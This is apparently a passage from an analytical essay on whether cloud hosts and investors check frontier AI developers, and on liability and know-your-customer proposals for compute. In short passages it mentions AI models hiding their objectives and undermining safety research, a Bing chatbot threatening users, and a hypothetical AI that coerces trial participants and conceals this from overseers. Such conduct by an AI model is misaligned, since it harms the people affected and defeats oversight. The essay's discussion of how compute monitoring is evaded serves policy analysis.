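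Hosts have a stronger reason not to inspect, since American aiding-and-abetting claims depend on what they know. But joint and several liability encourages a host to demand the safeguard only if the host can observe it. A law that makes hosts liable only for dangers they know about could therefore discourage the inspection that would make their liability useful.

### The case for more firms

Involving more firms can also make a model safer. A host or investor may notice a problem that the developer missed or chose to ignore. For example, if the developer and the host each run tests that miss 20 percent of dangerous flaws, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of those flaws get past both.

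This benefit depends on the firms testing independently. If they use the same tests, they will probably miss the same flaws. Each firm may also test less carefully because it expects the other to catch problems. If each then independently misses half the flaws, a quarter get past both, more than when the developer tested carefully alone.

A second firm also needs the power to act on what it finds. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a cloud company can control a smaller developer's access to customers. The cloud company can use that control to insist on safety, but it has less leverage over a developer like Anthropic, which sells through several clouds and directly to customers.

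A large cloud company can pay damages that would bankrupt a small developer. Its assets help victims only if the law makes the company liable, and liability prevents accidents only if the company can influence the developer. Cobbe and colleagues caution that some suppliers' services do not meaningfully affect an AI system's results. Making such a supplier pay might compensate victims without making the model any safer.

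Investors can have a reason to care about safety even if they are never liable. If the power-grid accident halved the value of Amazon's $239 billion stake in Anthropic, Amazon would lose about $120 billion, so cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point would be worth $1.2 billion. That is six times the cost of the safeguard and far more than the $50 million the investor saved under proportionate liability. Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that a lawsuit's damage to a company's reputation can deter the company more than the money it has to pay.

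This may be the best objection to the idea that divided responsibility leaves nobody with enough at stake. But a large stake also gives an investor reason to want faster growth. If the safeguard delayed the model and reduced the value of Amazon's holdings by 1 percent, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion, twice what it gained from the lower risk of an accident. With a shorter delay, the safeguard might still be worthwhile. The decisions of Amazon and other backers therefore depend on how they weigh a rare disaster against the more immediate losses from delay.

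## Do investors and cloud hosts act as a check on developers in practice?

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is large enough that a serious accident with Claude could cost Amazon far more than a safeguard would. That gives Amazon a motive to care about safety, but it can act as a check only if it can influence Anthropic's decisions and uses that influence to encourage caution rather than speed. Regulators and securities filings have revealed a good deal about backers' powers, but much less about how backers use them.

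### What the FTC found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the terms of those partnerships as of September 2024. The staff anonymized or redacted many of the terms, so the report often shows that "at least one" partnership contained a particular right without identifying the partnership.

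| Right | What the FTC staff found | What it could mean for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Equity** | Large stakes, though Amazon's and Google's reportedly carried no votes | The backer loses money if an accident hurts the developer, but may be unable to vote against a release |
| **Revenue share** | Income from the developer's models, reportedly including sales the developer made directly | The backer earns more when the developer sells more |
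| **Consultation** | Executives could advise the developer in at least one case, and received advance notice of important decisions in at least one | The backer can object before a decision takes effect |
| **Exclusivity and parity** | Some developers had to favor the backer's cloud, or treat it as well as their own service | The developer may have less freedom to release a model in stages |
| **Spending commitments** | Developers had to spend much of the investment on the backer's cloud | The backer gets part of its money back even if the developer does badly |
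| **Information** | Backers saw confidential data on finances and performance, and some placed engineers inside the developer | The backer may learn about a danger early |

The FTC was studying competition, and the rights it describes are mostly commercial, but some could affect safety in ways the firms may not have intended. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A cautious developer might want to release the model on its own service first, because it can watch its own traffic most closely and fix problems before the model reaches more customers.

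Spending commitments can also make a backer less careful about whom it funds. One cloud company wrote that if its partner defaulted, it still expected to recover the cost of the equipment it built for that partner by reselling the capacity or using it itself. This reasoning applied better to the investments of 2024 than to Amazon's present holdings, which are worth many times what Amazon paid.

The backers' access to information was more promising. They could learn how their partners developed and tested models, and one firm called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. But the backers wanted this knowledge partly to build rival models, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An engineer who joins a developer to learn its methods for training models quickly may never ask whether those models are safe, and may have nobody to report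 safety problems to.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and an independent trust control the company. Its cloud partners, Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the shares the public can buy but no vote except where the law requires one (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
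| **A** | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on most matters | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Generally none | Yes |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

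Amazon and Google together were expected to own about 28.4 percent of Anthropic after the listing. If they sold to an unaffiliated buyer, their Class N shares would generally become voting Class A shares, but even a buyer of both stakes could not outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's votes. Amazon and Google would still have no say. The founders' share disappears only after the number of founders still at the company, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. A contract also limits Google's holding to 15 percent, according to Nolan.

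The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic focused on its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed its S-1, they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Even so, the trust is the only outside body that can choose most of Anthropic's directors. Rijo reported that the amended filing of November 2 left this arrangement unchanged.

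The backers have little voting power, so Amazon cannot use its shares either to stop a dangerous release or to replace a board that delays a profitable one.

Contracts give the backers more influence than their shares do. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as saying it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

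Hosts can push Anthropic toward faster releases without asking for them, because a safety delay would postpone revenue from the new model but not Anthropic's payments for computing. Anthropic can probably withstand this pressure for now. Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion before it went public, which is enough to survive a delay of some months but would cover only a small part of its $895.4 billion in commitments.

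### What Anthropic told its investors about danger

Backers can't easily claim that they weren't warned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of the filing to risks to its business. The warnings cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and autonomous systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Anthropic also says that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Because Claude does a growing share of the company's safety research, a model that behaved badly could undermine the research meant to detect such behavior.

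The November amendment added that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. About a week later, the company said it had met that definition, based on what it expected of future models.

Public investors bought shares in record amounts despite the warnings, and the price rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News. They may have thought a catastrophe unlikely, or regarded the warnings as legal boilerplate. Limited liability would protect them even in a disaster, which gives them another reason to buy. Disclosure lets investors avoid a risk to themselves, but it does little for people outside the company unless enough investors refuse to invest.

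### Microsoft's position at OpenAI

Microsoft once had a closer view of OpenAI's board than Amazon or Google has of Anthropic's. It held an observer seat, which let it attend meetings without voting, but gave the seat up in 2024. The FTC staff noted that OpenAI still planned regular meetings with its major partners, partly to discuss safety and security. One person had also served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

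Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's new for-profit company under the agreement the two companies announced in October 2025, and it has the right to use OpenAI's technology. The power to stop a model on safety grounds belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the for-profit company's directors. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety committee can also order the company to halt a release.

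Microsoft's informal power has sometimes been much greater. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

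Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made it much harder for the board to carry out its decision to dismiss Altman. Microsoft was not simply overruling a safety decision, because the directors had not dismissed him over one dangerous model. Still, a developer's board can have full legal control and fail to enforce its decision if an investor can hire the staff, supply the computers and use the technology.

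### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a formal check on releases, a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in safety policies it published before Britain's AI summit in 2023. The two firms set capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed the board's review before its first release. Each firm could object to the other's plans, so in principle this was the strongest safety power that any outside backer was known to hold.

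In the best-known case, the board did not check Microsoft's work in advance. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that included results from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The New York Times reported in June 2024, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. It said the board approved the work later.

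OpenAI's directors did not learn about the breach in India through any official channel. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting and asked whether the director knew about it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when the records showed approval for only one.

Microsoft knew it was running the test, and some OpenAI employees knew that it had skipped the review. Microsoft could have waited, and OpenAI's managers could have objected, but the outside directors could not act because they had not heard about the test. The joint board relied on the two firms to disclose their plans and had no independent way to learn about them.

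With Bing, the developer tried to restrain its backer. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding its model to Bing too quickly, and that Microsoft went ahead. Soon after the launch that February, the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a reporter.

The board may have worked better at other times. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had much reason to announce it if the board delayed one or demanded a fix. The Adams estate alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o despite shortened testing, which would suggest otherwise, but no court has ruled on the allegation.

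### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit had collected calls from across Gaza and the West Bank and kept up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

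In May 2025, Microsoft said it had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products and found no evidence that the military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a new review with an outside law firm. On September 25, it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off a unit of Israel's defense ministry from certain storage and AI services. Its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work, continued.

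Microsoft's action against a military customer is the clearest public example of a major cloud company withdrawing AI services because of how a customer used them. It shows that a host can act against a powerful customer without a court order, but also that the host may know little about what the customer is doing. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as contracts and emails. Journalists with sources inside the military had found what Microsoft's earlier review missed. For months, Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's work for the military, and the company had dismissed some of them.

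Cutting off the unit did not necessarily stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and, according to sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not confirm this. If a customer who is refused by one host just moves to another, the refusal protects the first host's reputation more than the people under surveillance.

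The case is also an imperfect guide to frontier models because the customer was a deployer, and the problem was how it used storage and AI tools. Microsoft did not have to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly, or give up revenue from a partner in which it had invested billions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

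Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude and also sell services to the military, so they faced a difficult decision when Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that no firm doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. If the law had supported that demand, the three companies could have lost their military contracts unless they stopped selling Claude and renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

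The formal designation was narrower. In March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. The cloud companies helped Anthropic survive a dispute over its safety limits, although they had a commercial reason to keep selling a popular model. None of them stopped selling their other services to the Pentagon in protest. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military.

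Some investors appear to have wanted a compromise. Reuters reported in March that several had urged Anthropic's executives to calm the dispute. Urging calm is not the same as asking the company to drop its limits, but the investors had less reason than Anthropic to value those limits and as much reason to fear losing customers.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that it was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, Nolan reported.

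In its public dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse because it sets the terms on which customers use Claude. Its hosts could have weakened its position by dropping it, and the government tried to make them do so. Proposals to use cloud hosts as a check on developers should account for the possibility that a government with the power to order hosts to cut off reckless developers could also use that power to punish a careful one.

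### SpaceX's claimed right to withdraw

One host has publicly claimed the power to cut off a developer on safety grounds. When SpaceX agreed to rent computers to Anthropic in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote that it could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He also said SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their technology good for people, which suggests that SpaceX judged the customer to some extent before the deal.

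Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release did not mention this right. Musk also did not explain who would decide whether Claude had harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

SpaceX may not need a special clause to end its agreements with Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can give 90 days' notice on the first of two agreements starting in January 2027, and on the second starting in March 2027. SpaceX could then leave for any reason. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that a short commitment also lets SpaceX take capacity back to train its own model, Grok. If SpaceX gave notice after an accident with Claude, outsiders would struggle to tell whether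 it was acting on safety concerns or trying to hurt a competitor.

The rent gives SpaceX a strong reason not to use its power to leave. At full delivery, the two agreements would bring it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. The threat to leave is most credible if SpaceX could quickly find another customer or needed the computers itself, but in either case Anthropic's safety record would be only part of SpaceX's reason for leaving.

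### Do backers add scrutiny or speed?

The table compares the four episodes in which a backer or host made a decision, along with SpaceX's unused power.

| Episode | Who raised the problem | Who could act | What the backer or host did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 in India, 2022** | OpenAI employees | Microsoft, OpenAI and their joint board | Microsoft ran the test before the review |
| **Altman's dismissal, 2023** | OpenAI's directors | The directors, and Microsoft informally | Microsoft offered to hire Altman and the staff |
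| **Israeli surveillance, 2025** | Journalists and Microsoft employees | Microsoft | Microsoft cut off some services |
| **Pentagon dispute, 2026** | Anthropic | Anthropic, the government and three cloud companies | The cloud companies kept selling Claude for other work |
| **SpaceX's lease, 2026** | Nobody so far | SpaceX | SpaceX reserved the right to withdraw |

On the optimistic view, backers are well placed to check developers. Their access means they know more than regulators or the public about how developers work. They also have money and reputations to protect, and technical staff who could understand a safety test. Microsoft showed in 2025 that a host can refuse service, and OpenAI showed, through its joint board with Microsoft, that a developer will sometimes accept outside review. Backers can also protect a developer's safety limits, as the cloud companies partly did in the Pentagon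 dispute.

The pessimistic reading fits the record better. No backer in these episodes stopped or delayed a frontier model because it was unsafe. The one refusal of service was over a customer's surveillance, and it came after journalists had exposed it. Microsoft had a formal role in reviewing releases but skipped the review for its own test. Most of the backers' known contract rights concern revenue, access to technology and equal treatment, and nearly all of these rights are worth more when the developer sells more.

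Even careful backers can fail to restrain a developer. Suppose an Amazon executive thinks Anthropic should test a new model for another month. Amazon can't order the delay, and if it refused to list the model on Bedrock, customers could buy it from Google's cloud or from Anthropic directly. Amazon would lose sales, and the public would be hardly any safer. A refusal puts much more pressure on a developer that depends on a single host, as OpenAI once did, or when all the large hosts refuse together, though competition law might discourage them from agreeing to do that.

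Five episodes are too few to estimate how often backers intervene, and four of them involve Microsoft. The five also include only cases that became public. A host might persuade a developer to fix a model before launch, or an investor might decline to fund a reckless startup, without outsiders hearing of it. Private pressure to release a model sooner would be just as hard to see. Whistleblowers and journalists are more likely to expose a skipped review than a successful one, which makes backers look worse, while companies have an incentive to publicize the times they acted responsibly.

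## Could cloud hosts be required to check the customers and models they serve?

Cloud hosts have seldom used their power over developers to promote safety, so some researchers and lawmakers want to require them to. Similarly, banks must already look for signs of money laundering and airlines must verify passengers' identities, although neither commits the crimes these checks target.

### When it pays to use a gatekeeper

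The law professor Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalize someone who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. A gatekeeper has power because the wrongdoer needs something from it, like an auditor's signature or, in this case, computing power. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for using one:

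1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Direct penalties can deter a company like Anthropic, which has assets and a reputation to lose in the United States. They do much less to deter a customer hiding behind a shell company, a startup that would go bankrupt, or a developer in a country that ignores American judgments. The argument for requiring hosts to check their customers and models is therefore strongest for the developers that are hardest to punish.

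Hosts also meet the second condition fairly well. They earn more when customers use more computing, and under American aiding-and-abetting law they face less legal risk if they don't know what customers are doing.

The third condition causes the most trouble. Suppose checks cost a host $20 million a year and prevent $50 million of an expected $100 million in harm. If half the customers it turned away did the same harm using another host, the benefit would fall to $25 million. If four in five did, the benefit would be $10 million, less than the checks cost. A duty on one host may therefore be wasteful even if the same duty on every large host is worthwhile.

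The cost of checking depends on what the host has to detect. The host already records customers' names and computing use for billing, but it would have to test a model to find out whether the model gives dangerous advice. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent customers, who might face delays or lose access.

Gatekeepers may not be worth their cost even when they are effective. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. Nobody has established this for cloud hosts, which is a reason to start with inexpensive checks.

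### Two proposals

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a scheme modeled on banking rules. It would apply to customers whose total computing use passes a threshold, which they suggest setting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. The host would watch for customers approaching the threshold, with warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 percent of it.

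The host would identify each customer above the threshold, along with its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against official registries, ask what the computing was for and keep records. It would also report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or those asking for far more computing than today's leading models needed.

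Egan and Heim see an advantage in regulating cloud hosts over export controls on chips, because a host can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after a company ships it abroad.

Companies may ignore such rules and customers may evade them, as happened in banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but so did evasion, as customers split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

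*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud hosts. The table includes the paper's assessment of what was technically feasible at the time.

| Role | What the host does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Securing** | Protects models from theft and data centers from attack | Good against opportunists, inadequate against state-backed hackers |
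| **Keeping records** | Stores who used how much computing, for investigators to consult after an incident | High, since hosts already keep much of this |
| **Verifying** | Checks customers' identities and whether their use matches what they declared | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of computing; not for training data or safety tests |
| **Enforcing** | Slows or cuts off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account; not possible for one model without seeing the customer's code or data |

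A host could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. This would catch a developer that skipped the notification, but the host would learn nothing about whether the model was safe.

### What a host can see

A host that rents machines to a developer learns about a training run in stages:

1. **The order.** The customer asks for tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually after negotiating with the sales team. The host learns who is paying and can guess that the purpose is training.
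2. **The run.** The host can measure how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data the machines exchange. Training tends to keep the chips steadily busy, with little traffic to the outside world.
3. **The total.** The host can estimate the number of operations from its billing records.
4. **The result.** The customer has a trained model. The host does not know what data went into it, what it can do or whether anyone tested it.

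The estimate in the third stage is a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If a customer ran 40,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 34 percent of that speed, it would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in California's SB 53. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take around 60,000 chips over the same period at the same efficiency. Hosts would need a common method for calculating compute, or they could disagree about which customers had crossed the threshold.

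Software can also help identify the type of work. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier distinguished ten AI model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But in such studies, researchers usually ran the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Even with a 5 percent error rate, a classifier would misjudge 50 of every 1,000 jobs, so a host would need to question customers before reporting them to a regulator.

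Everyday use is harder to check because the danger lies in what a model writes, and writing instructions for making nerve gas takes no more computing than writing harmless ones. A host that only rents out machines may be able to tell that a customer is serving a model to many users, but it cannot read those users' questions. When the host runs the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock, the questions pass through its systems and it can filter them.

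Neither proposal makes much use of this second position. Egan and Heim leave out everyday use, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, although they say the same roles could apply to those services. Both proposals therefore focus on training, where a host can measure a model's size but not its behavior.

### What a customer can hide

*Confidential computing* uses encryption and special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. The host's staff cannot read the data, but the host still knows who the customer is and how many chips the customer is using. The same hardware might let a developer prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model, but Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

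In their privacy terms, hosts promise not to look at customers' content except to keep the service running or obey the law. A new law could therefore require them to look at more, but it could not make them read data that their hardware prevents them from reading.

A customer can also split its work among hosts. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 operations at each host, a developer could divide a run of 10^27 among eleven hosts and stay below the threshold at each one. Few hosts have enough chips for this, and training is slower when the machines are far apart. A developer might instead train for a month with one host and then take the unfinished model to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want hosts to measure the speed of a run as well as its total operations, so that they can spot a frontier-sized project early.

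Hosts could compare records to catch more customers who split their work among several hosts, but sharing customer information with competitors may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what hosts may share, like the guidance American authorities gave on sharing information about cyberattacks.

Detection may also become less reliable as training methods change. Many developers now have a model generate large numbers of answers and then learn from how those answers are scored. That stage looks more like everyday use than the steady training runs described above.

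### Attempts to make it law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to run customer identification programs, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security. They would also have had to report any deal they knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Alibaba would have triggered a report if it had rented enough chips from AWS to train such a model, but an American developer like Anthropic would not have.

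"Knowledge" had a broader meaning here than in *Garcia*. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, it included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from willful blindness. A host therefore could not have avoided the duty by refusing to look.

The industry objected to the work involved. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked that hosts be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. This would take little work, but a dishonest customer would sign a false certification. Heim and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which the host collects a declaration and then compares it with the customer's actual computing use.

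*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule was based on two presidential orders, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the one that dealt with AI training.

California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

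The bill's threshold left a gap because a cluster could fall well below it and still perform 10^26 operations in three months. A cluster of 40,000 H100s, with a peak speed of about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, could do this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, imposes no duties on cluster operators.

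Since then, American efforts have focused on China. The bipartisan Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop customers from getting around export controls by renting advanced chips in third countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule adds controls on certain foreign data center activities.

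| | Customers of concern | Host's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commerce proposal, 2024** | Foreign customers | Verify identity and report large training runs | Not enacted |
| **SB 1047** | Anyone using enough computing to train a covered model | Verify identity and purpose, keep records, be able to shut down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| **Cloud Security Act** | Those suspected of misuse | May report them | Introduced in June 2026 |
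| **BIS rule, 2026** | Those evading export controls through other countries | Follow the new controls | Issued in November 2026 |

Hosts will probably have to learn more about who their customers are to obey the November rule, but the rule's purpose is to deny chips to China. It would give a host no reason to intervene if an approved American customer trained a dangerous model.

### A foreign model with open weights

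An *open-weight* model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Suppose the pharmacy chain builds its dosing chatbot on such a model from a small Chinese laboratory with no American assets. The laboratory trained it in China, so no American host saw the training. A cloud company downloaded the weights and put the model in its marketplace, and it now runs the model for customers. If patients receive the wrong dose and the pharmacy cannot pay, the cloud company may be the only other firm a court can reach.

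The cloud company also has more control over the model than it has over Claude. It can retrain the model if the license allows, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to retrain Claude.

How much a duty would achieve depends on where the model runs:

| Where it runs | What the cloud company can see | What it can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| **In its marketplace** | The model, the buyer and, if its terms allow, the prompts | Test, filter, monitor and withdraw the model |
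| **On machines a customer rents** | The customer and the amount of computing | Verify identity and act on specific warnings |
| **On the customer's own machines** | Nothing | Nothing |

Kraakman's third condition explains why duties on the marketplace would work better against accidents than against attacks. The pharmacy wants a convenient service and has no reason to avoid a safety filter. An attacker can download the same weights and run them privately, so a marketplace filter would hardly slow the attacker down.

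Existing law may already give the patients a claim. In Texas, for example, a company that sells a product it did not make can be liable if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. The law is unsettled on whether a model that customers use through the cloud counts as a product. The EU's liability rules for importers could lead to a similar result.

Although the cloud company did not create the defect, it chose to sell the model, and it can decline to list one that it cannot test. But unlimited liability might make cloud companies drop open-weight models altogether. Customers could then run them on rented machines with no filters, which would be worse for the patients. A duty to test for serious dangers and respond to reports seems better than responsibility for every wrong answer.

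Hosts would also need some assurance that testing would not count against them. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts because it screened them. CompuServe had escaped liability four years earlier because a court believed, wrongly according to Zittrain, that the company could not screen what users uploaded. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996. A law for cloud hosts could similarly provide that a required test is not evidence of wrongdoing, but still penalize a host that finds a serious danger and ignores it.

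### Surveillance, cost, relocation and conflicts of interest

Customers might fear that a host checking for dangerous AI would read their data or pass it to the government. Heim and colleagues reply that most of their scheme needs only names, chip hours and power use, and that few customers are large enough to fall under it. Their reply is convincing for training but not for everyday use, where a host must read prompts to find dangerous ones. Foreign customers have further reason to worry, because in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a host's power to cut off customers also needs clear rules and a right of appeal.

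**Cost to small providers.** Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A small cloud company could not afford anything similar. A high threshold would exempt it, because it lacks the chips to train a frontier model. The cost objection is stronger against the 2024 Commerce proposal, which required audits and had an "expansive" scope that included domain name services, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

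A developer could avoid the checks by renting computers in another country. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the one that coordinates rules on money laundering, and suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that join. This could work while the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, but it would also encourage other countries to make their own. The November rule shows that the US government is willing to regulate data centers abroad, though so far it has done so to keep chips from China, not to make models safer.

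If cloud hosts had to check their customers, Amazon would have conflicts of interest in checking Anthropic. It might overlook a violation that could delay a release because it is an investor, but it is also a competitor and might be too strict or misuse what it learned. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that close partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they recommend outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on the partnerships.

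Giving the host less discretion would also help. If Amazon had to send a regulator its records of chip hours, and the regulator compared them with Anthropic's own reports, Amazon would have to falsify data to protect its partner. This comparison would not work for Gemini, because Google both trains the model and owns the data centers. A regulator would have to inspect the data centers itself.

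## Which liability, insurance and investment rules have been proposed?

Checks by cloud hosts could uncover some dangerous customers and models, but they would not compensate anyone. Other proposals would change who pays for harm, so that firms have more to lose if they neglect safety. A safeguard may go unfunded because the developer has too few assets, victims cannot prove fault, firms do not know about the danger, or each firm waits for another to act. Each proposal addresses only some of these problems.

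In the power-grid accident, a $200 million safeguard halves a 2 percent chance of $50 billion in damage. A developer with only $10 billion to lose would not buy the safeguard, because it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $100 million.

### Strict liability with punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that developers should pay for the harm their models cause even if they were careful. American law already treats some activities this way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under one widely cited test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and poses a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, so the key issue is whether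 it is dangerous enough.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer was at fault, but they would still have to show that the model caused their injuries. Weil thinks strict liability would also encourage safety research, because developers would gain from inventing better precautions, whereas a negligence rule only requires them to use established ones.

Neither effect helps if the developer cannot pay. Weil would therefore charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The calculation has three steps:

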